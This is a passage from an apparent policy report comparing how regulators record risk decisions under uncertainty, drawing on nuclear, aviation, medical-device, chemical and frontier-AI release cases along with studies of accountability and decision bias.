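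That spread matters because AI would account for half of the new total if damage doubles, and four-fifths if it rises fivefold. The study describes all its estimates as highly uncertain, because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. It concludes that AI companies should test for this ability and consider safeguards if it emerges. The figures support that conclusion, since even the low end is a large sum. They are less useful for deciding on a particular release, and the experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most.

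The UK's AI Security Institute has studied the effect of safeguards, which benchmark scores alone leave out. It proposes testing each safeguard separately and combining the results into an estimate of how much they slow attackers down. Developers would then use that estimate in an "uplift model" of how far the obstacles discourage misuse. This seems better than reporting only a refusal rate, because the delay a safeguard causes is closer to what matters. But developers would still have to guess how easily a real criminal gives up.

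### How EU food assessors state their uncertainty

These models will all leave out some uncertainty. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, has a procedure for this in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018). Its assessors list the sources of uncertainty that could affect a conclusion and analyse separately those they can. They then judge the combined effect of as many of these sources as possible and express it as a probability or a range of probabilities. This last step is an expert judgement about the whole assessment, which can draw on calculations but also takes their weaknesses into account.

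The experts separately list whatever they can't include in the probability, describing each item and any assumption they made about it. Readers then know that the probability holds only if those assumptions are correct. EFSA also defines its probability terms. "Likely" means 66 to 90 percent, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 10 percent. If assessors can't give even a rough probability, they should say so and avoid words like "probably", which imply one.

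An entry for an AI release might read: "We are 80 to 95 percent certain that this model will contribute to fewer than ten serious attacks in its first six months. This assumes that nobody steals the model. We could not estimate the effect of jailbreaks shared in private." The figures are invented, but an analyst could write such an entry with today's evidence. It would be more informative than the word "medium" in the form for Astra. After six months, others could compare it with what happened, and over many releases they could learn whose estimates to trust.

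The procedure suits ordinary harms better than catastrophes. The lowest band on EFSA's standard scale, "almost impossible", runs from 0 to 1 percent. It covers both a 1 percent chance of a multibillion-dollar attack on the financial system, which is serious, and a one-in-a-million chance, which may not be. Assessors can give a narrower range if they have grounds for it, but for AI they usually won't, and people have little experience judging such small probabilities well.

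### The dispute over rough numbers

Defenders of quantitative models argue that explicit figures expose disagreements. Suppose one expert thinks attackers get in 30 percent of the time and reach the data in 20 percent of those cases, while another thinks they get in 60 percent of the time but reach the data in only 10 percent of those cases. Both arrive at 6 percent overall, so they would seem to agree if asked only for the total. Yet one has more reason to invest in keeping attackers out and the other in protecting the data. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* makes this argument for Bayesian networks, in reply to a suggestion that experts who know a model well could estimate the total risk directly.

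Companies could get part of this benefit without numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, advises companies to describe the sequence of steps an attacker would have to take and to state the key assumptions, both of which a company could do in words. With numbers, an analyst can also change one assumption at a time and recalculate to see which matters most.

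Critics reply that numbers also make guesses look like measurements. A total of 6 percent looks equally reliable whether it comes from thousands of recorded attacks or from six people's guesses. The SaferAI modellers report ranges for this reason, but an official may remember only the middle of the range. At Davis-Besse, some NRC officials accepted the later shutdown date largely because of an estimate whose uncertainty nobody had analysed.

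In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues more broadly that treating AI's harms as risks is itself a policy choice. Risk regulation has trouble with harms that are hard to count, and it often gives the public few ways to take part. It can also draw attention away from other legal tools, such as liability for damage or licences with conditions. An agency that describes its task as keeping risk below a limit may have already decided, without debate, that people will use the technology and that some of them will be harmed.

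Her criticism applies most strongly to the acceptance criterion. How many attacks a society should tolerate in return for a useful product is a political question that no survey of security experts can answer. Her criticism is weaker as a reason to avoid estimates, because officials who refuse to estimate still accept some level of risk when they allow a release, without stating what it is. A sensible record would keep the estimate, signed by analysts, separate from the acceptance criterion and the reasons for it, signed by the decision authority.

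### Choosing without probabilities

Some methods need no agreed probabilities. For example, LIC-504 permits a bounding analysis, in which showing that the worst case is tolerable is enough to make the decision. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol worked much like this. If a model is unable to automate AI research, nobody has to estimate how likely it is to do so harmfully.

Bounding is less helpful for Astra. In the worst case, all the safeguards fail and anyone can use the model's full hacking ability. OpenAI clearly considers this unacceptable, since it restricts that ability. A regulator who relied on bounding alone would have to forbid the release of every model at this level, however good its safeguards. Bounding therefore works for weak models but stops being useful at about the point where the decisions become difficult.

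Robust decision making is more flexible. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies it to frontier AI. Analysts test each option against hundreds of plausible futures rather than trying to predict the most likely one. They look for the conditions under which each option fails, and prefer options that do reasonably well in most futures.

The table below is a small version with invented figures. It shows the number of serious cyberattacks a year for three options in three futures. A release helps attackers, but it also helps defenders find and repair flaws.

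| Option | Safeguards hold | Safeguards leak | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 20 | 40 | 150 |
| Release to vetted defenders only | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| No release | 50 | 50 | 50 |

One way to compare the options is by regret, the number of attacks above the best result in the same column. A broad release could lead to 100 more attacks than the best choice, and withholding the model could lead to 30 more. Releasing it only to vetted defenders would lead to at most 10 more, so it is the most robust option by this measure.

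With the table, officials can also choose without knowing exactly how likely the safeguards are to fail completely. In this example, a release to vetted defenders beats no release, on average, as long as that probability is below 60 percent, so people who disagree about whether it is 5 or 40 percent can still agree on the choice.

But the method doesn't remove value judgments or guesswork. An official who wanted to avoid the worst possible outcome would choose no release, because its worst result is 50 attacks, while the vetted release could lead to 60. Nothing in the table shows whether that official is wrong. Filling in the nine cells also takes much the same knowledge of attackers, safeguards and damage that the quantitative models lack. The table has no column for a future in which someone steals the model, so it has the same completeness uncertainty as a PRA.

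Mengesha thinks that people who can't agree on probabilities can at least disclose what they would do if a danger appeared. He proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans that state what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. He expects resistance, since companies like to keep their options open. Badly chosen triggers also cause problems, because false alarms erode trust and missed dangers let harm build up.

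Such a plan could fill part of the gap in the form for Astra. For example, OpenAI could state that it will suspend wider hacking access within a day if someone finds a universal jailbreak, without estimating how likely such a jailbreak is. Officials and the company would still have to agree in advance which jailbreaks are serious enough to require suspension. The only scale they have for this is the one that Anthropic and other companies have begun to draft, and it has no agreed cut-off.

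## What the cases share and what made a record binding

Without an agreed cut-off, a developer could file a careful plan for handling dangerous jailbreaks and never have to act on it. Likewise, some records about reactors, aircraft, medical devices and chemicals committed officials to a course of action, while others left them free to carry on as before.

| | NRC: LIC-504 | FAA: 787 battery | FDA: IDx-DR | EPA: new chemicals | Commerce: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | EU: model report |
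|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | NRC staff | FAA (conditions), Boeing (safety assessment) | FDA reviewers | EPA assessors | Commerce Secretary | Developer |
| Trigger | New hazard, or no suitable process | Novel design feature | New kind of device | Company's notice | Reported jailbreak; other reasons disputed | Release of a model with systemic risk |
| Required entries | Issue, options, reasons, decision; forms optional | Nine conditions; a draft circular advised justifying assumptions | Benefits, risks, controls; uncertainty ratings since 2019 | One of five findings | Legal ground and kind of risk | Why the risk is acceptable, and when that would cease to hold |
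| Acceptance criterion | Numerical guides that managers may depart from | Failure rates per flight hour | "Reasonable assurance"; trial targets set by the maker | "Unreasonable risk", with no number | None stated | Developer sets its own |
| If information is missing | A plant that meets the rules keeps running | Boeing has to show compliance | Device stays in the strictest class | EPA must restrict the chemical | No rule | Part of the report can follow 15 business days later |
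| Who can read or challenge it | Public in the arcing-fault case; staff can dissent | Public could comment on the conditions | Public reads a summary | Company can dispute the terms | Private letter, later leaked; little court review | AI Office; public sees at most a summary |
| Monitoring | Staff choose the checks | Maintenance checks; grounding after failures | No review date | Tests under the order | Developer reports misuse | Updates, every six months for the most capable models |

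The length of a record had little to do with whether it was binding. LIC-504 has the fullest set of entries, but staff may skip many of them and managers may reject the advice. The EPA's finding can do little more than repeat the wording of the statute, yet it obliges the agency to restrict a chemical.

### What gave a record force

The legal default did the most to make a record binding. The EPA used to drop most new-chemical notices without completing a review, but now it must issue an order when it lacks information. NRC staff faced the opposite default with arcing faults, and could leave open how many plants were vulnerable. However, a default can force officials to act without determining how strict they must be. The EPA rarely bans a new chemical, and its managers can make orders as mild as they choose, provided the orders protect against unreasonable risk.

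Limits fixed in advance also constrained people. IDx only narrowly met its sensitivity target, and could not have changed it afterwards unnoticed. Nobody had written down a limit for Davis-Besse, so in 2004 the NRC could still argue about which one applied. But Boeing had a limit and met it exactly with failure data from a different product. A limit puts pressure on whoever produces the estimate to meet it, and is little protection unless someone checks where the estimate came from.

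A reviewer needs the power to object. No other department had to sign the order against Anthropic's models, and METR could criticise Anthropic's Risk Report but not delay a release. That power isn't enough on its own. FAA engineers could have rejected Boeing's safety assessment but didn't notice the missing assumption. EPA scientists did object, and managers marked them down for it.

Publishing a risk finding does not commit a regulator to act on it. The NRC published its arcing-fault figures, including the large increase at one plant, but required nothing new of operators. Publication does make the next reviewer's work much easier. GAO had to piece together the Davis-Besse decision from emails and interviews, while a reader of the FDA's summary can recalculate the IDx-DR results in a few minutes.

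A duty to reopen the decision is the least tested of these. The FDA set no date for reviewing its judgement on IDx-DR, although later devices rely on that judgement. The EU code includes such a duty, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August. The duty also depends on an earlier entry in the record. After a battery fire during development in 2006, Boeing might have reconsidered its assumption about neighbouring cells if it had written that assumption down.

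Six cases are too few to rank these features, especially as several of them usually occur together. There are larger studies of one narrower question, what agencies do when the White House tells them to document uncertainty.

### How often US agencies analyse uncertainty

In *The Challenges of Improving the Economic Analysis of Pending Regulations*, Fraas and Lutter (2010), who had both worked at OMB, checked how well the EPA followed the 2003 Circular A-4, including its requirement to quantify uncertainty in the largest rules. They started with the 14 major environmental rules that the EPA issued between January 2005 and September 2009, nearly all of them large enough for the requirement to apply. One had no economic analysis, although OMB estimated its costs at $7.3 billion a year, so 13 remained to check.

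Fraas and Lutter checked whether each rule's analysis treated uncertainty quantitatively in three areas: how strongly people's health responds to a pollutant, how much of it they are exposed to, and what the rule costs. Most analyses did not do so for exposure or costs, and as many did so for none of the three areas as for all three. The grading was also lenient, since Fraas and Lutter say they passed the air pollution rules on health effects more for effort than for the adequacy of the analysis.

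Agencies followed the circular much more often when doing so took little work. Eleven of the 13 analyses used both of its prescribed discount rates for future costs and benefits, 3 and 7 percent. An analyst can add a second discount rate during OMB's review, but a probability distribution for exposure takes months of work.

The missing analysis matters most when the range of estimates includes both good and bad results. For the 2008 ozone standard, OMB reported annual benefits of $1.6 billion to $14.9 billion and costs of $6.7 billion to $7.7 billion. The net benefit could therefore be anywhere between

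1.6 − 7.7 = −$6.1 billion and 14.9 − 6.7 = +$8.2 billion.

Readers can't tell from these ranges whether a net loss is very unlikely or as likely as not; they would need a probability distribution. But for the 2005 rule on pollution that drifts between states, even the lowest estimate of benefits was six times the highest estimate of costs, so a better analysis of uncertainty would hardly have affected the conclusion.

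The two best analyses were for drinking water rules, for which Congress had separately required a study of health risks and costs and specified its seven parts. Two rules are a tiny sample, but the result fits the pattern in the table, where statutes bound officials more tightly than guidance did. Fraas and Lutter doubted that compliance would improve unless the leaders of OMB and the agencies pushed for it.

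Other reviews are broader but provide less information about uncertainty. *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* scored that year's economically significant proposals from 0 to 5 on several criteria and found that the average quality was not high, though somewhat better than in earlier scorecards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2014) covered 203 rules and checked whether agencies had stated a purpose, set out costs and benefits and discussed alternatives. GAO did not include uncertainty among the elements it checked, so an agency could do well in that review without mentioning it.

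*Guidance Is Not Enough* attributes poor compliance partly to agencies' lack of training and staff. When OMB proposed a new circular in 2023, people commented mostly on its wording and paid little attention to these needs. The EPA's chemicals programme once had two or three health assessors, and an agency with so few will not produce the probability distributions that a circular calls for.

It is harder to establish whether the analyses changed any decisions. GAO's *Regulatory Reform* (1998) examined 20 economic analyses from before Circular A-4 and found that 12 had helped officials identify or carry out cost-effective options. Only one had gone through independent peer review. The market-oriented Mercatus Center's *Agency Analysis Rarely Used to Inform Regulatory Decisions* is much more pessimistic, but it measures use by whether an agency claimed, or appeared, to have used its analysis.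 An agency can make that claim falsely, or use an analysis without mentioning it.

An analysis should not always determine the decision it informs. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) points out that officials must also weigh the law, practicality and who gains or loses. This makes a written explanation more necessary, because officials who depart from the figures for a good reason can use it to state that reason.

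### Whether having to justify a decision improves it

Experiments can test the effect of writing more directly because researchers can assign the task at random. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) ran three experiments with samples of US adults chosen to match the population. Before choosing a policy, participants either wrote a few sentences of explanation, worked through a simple cost-benefit calculation, did both, or did neither.

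In one experiment, participants read about a highway bill backed by either their own party or the other one. They then estimated what cutting half an hour from a trip was worth. The calculation multiplied their answer by 10 billion and subtracted the bill's cost of $15 billion. Any answer above $1.50 gave a positive result, but participants were free to ignore the calculation.

The other two experiments tested whether people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths, and whether they ignore scale. If the procedure works well, people in the scale experiment should respond more to whether a crop insurance scheme creates 500 jobs or 2,500.

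| Bias | Participants | Effect with no procedure | Change from calculation | Change from written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring one's own party's bill | 4,679 | 29.7 points | −10.9 | Almost none |
| Gambling more when options appear as losses | 1,975 | 28.3 points | −9.5 | −4.4 |
| Ignoring scale (extra support for 2,500 jobs) | 1,171 | 0.2 points | +5.3 | +10.1 |

Written reasons had no measurable effect on party-loyalty bias, which is probably the closest of the biases to an official's wish to reach a certain answer. They helped most with the scale bias, but that result narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The calculation reduced two of the biases by about a third, and its effect on the gain-and-loss bias came mostly from people who also wrote reasons. Oddly, attempting the calculation seemed to reduce party-loyalty bias whether or not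 people got it right.

The survey respondents were ordinary citizens, and Chen and Libgober warn against applying the figures to real policymakers. Still, the results lend some support to forms with specific entries, such as the key technical inputs in LIC-504. An official who only has to "explain the decision" can write a fluent paragraph without looking at anything new.

The timing of a record may matter as much as its content. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) gave serving Chinese judges material that made them dislike a defendant. Judges who wrote their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than those who decided immediately. A compulsory pause had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from taking time to think rather than from the writing itself. When judges delegated the writing, as many do to clerks, their biases got stronger.

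In a regulator, staff usually write the document and a director signs it. Staff who analyse a problem before the director has a view are in a better position than a clerk who defends a ruling, but the director may still gain little from a document someone else wrote. Directors could gain more by writing half a page of their own reasons before reading the recommendation.

Requiring justification can also backfire. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2024) reports survey experiments in which politicians who had to justify how they evaluated policy information relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the information. This is discouraging for orders signed by political appointees, such as Lutnick's.

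The type of task also matters. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for how it turned out. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) compared the two in three studies. Process accountability led to better judgements in simple tasks, where each clue counts on its own, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Accidents such as the 787 battery fires often involve complex tasks.

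A decision record is mostly a form of process accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a forecasting study, found that this kind of accountability helped people share knowledge, but that forecasters who answered for both process and results were more accurate than those who answered for process alone. Regulators could add accountability for results by comparing each record with what happened later, provided its predictions were specific enough to be wrong. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), which reviewed decades of such research for intelligence agencies, concluded that accountability is "no panacea" and that agencies should first test new forms of it in controlled trials.

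### Japan before Fukushima

Critics of documentation complain not only that it fails to help but, more seriously, that officials can use a technically respectable document to avoid learning something they would rather not know. Japan had probabilistic risk assessments, draft safety goals and periodic safety reviews before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* (Juraku and Sugawara, 2021) draws on documents and interviews to examine why these tools had done so little to improve oversight.

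In 2006 a committee of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, proposed that a reactor's core damage frequency should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. One Japanese safety expert estimated that calculated frequencies were 100 to 1,000 times lower. But the calculations left out external events such as earthquakes and tsunamis, which some specialists had long suspected were the largest risk in Japan. The expert knew this but believed, without clear evidence, that the margin would cover those events.

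Some invented figures show how little such a margin can mean. Suppose the calculated frequency is 1 in a million a year, and a tsunami big enough to wreck the core arrives once in 1,000 years. The total is

0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001 per year,

which is ten times the proposed limit. The hundredfold margin applied only to the accidents in the model.

In the 1990s, some of the regulators' experts intended plant operators to include external events in the second round of reviews, ten years after the first, but operators added little beyond earthquakes. Juraku and Sugawara attribute the delay to what the anthropologist Steve Rayner called "uncomfortable knowledge", information that endangers an institution. Supporters of nuclear power had told the public that the plants were absolutely safe. A wider assessment might have produced figures that failed the proposed goals, so it stayed on the list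 of future tasks. Similarly, after an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, agencies discussed planning for nuclear emergencies caused by natural disasters but left the emergency framework unchanged, arguing that a change might alarm local residents.

Juraku and Sugawara also describe a tendency towards "automated decision making", in which officials compare a figure with a goal and treat the result as the answer, so that nobody has to take responsibility for a judgement. The preset limits that worked well for IDx-DR carry this danger. In their view, the reforms after 2011 did not remove the tendency. The new regulator made risk assessments mandatory, but in its reviews of severe accident measures it uses them only to look for accident sequences missing from its own list.

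Their study is mainly about how Japanese institutions used risk concepts, and it does not show that better paperwork would have prevented the disaster. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite it when they say that superficial risk management contributed directly to the accident, which is more than this evidence supports. They also draw the opposite lesson about documents. They want AI developers to record how they trade risks off against other aims, rather than write less, and they want official guidance on how to avoid overlooking known problems.

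Without a record, nobody can trace an error. Earlier experts had written down their plans to include external events, which helped Juraku and Sugawara show that officials had neglected those events. They could also show that the committee had presented the safety goals as the start of a trial, while others later used them as proof that the plants were already safe. The NTSB could trace Boeing's mistake to a single nail test because the test report still existed. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, even the NRC's motive remained in dispute.

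But the Japanese case shows that listing an omission isn't enough. Experts had named external events as a gap, but it stayed open for years because no one had to close it by a certain date or stop relying on the figures in the meantime. An entry for factors left out of the analysis, like the one in LIC-504, needs a deadline and someone responsible for it.

### Delay, defensive writing and secrecy

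Writing takes time. Chen and Libgober recount that some scholars argue the duty to explain has made US rulemaking rigid and slow, while others consider the worry more theoretical than real. In the arcing-fault case, the demand for a proper risk estimate caused years of delay, while writing up the answer on immediate safety took only weeks. In real emergencies, the NRC's rule is to act first and write within a month, so the writing causes almost no delay.

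Defensive writing is harder to prevent. US courts began to enforce the duty to give reasons more strictly in the 1960s and 1970s, and agencies responded by writing longer records so that courts would not overturn their rules. A long record may satisfy a judge but still make the most important assumption hard to find. The fear of criticism can also distort the decision itself. Chen and Libgober cite a 1999 review by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock, who found that accountability can make bias worse when one choice looks easier to justify than another. Juraku and Sugawara suspect that this happens at Japan's new regulator, because critics would accuse it of giving in to the industry if it relaxed any requirement on the strength of a risk assessment. Opening the record with a short statement of the driving factors and key assumptions would help readers, but it would not reduce officials'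 fear of criticism.

Disclosure can do real damage when a record describes a working jailbreak or a weakness in a reactor's defences, but few entries contain such details. For those that do, California's rule that developers keep the unredacted version is a sensible model, provided that someone outside the organisation has the right to read it. Officials should also have to state what harm they expect from disclosure. In Japan, agencies worried that it would cause unrest among people living near the plants, who would have benefited most from a better emergency plan.
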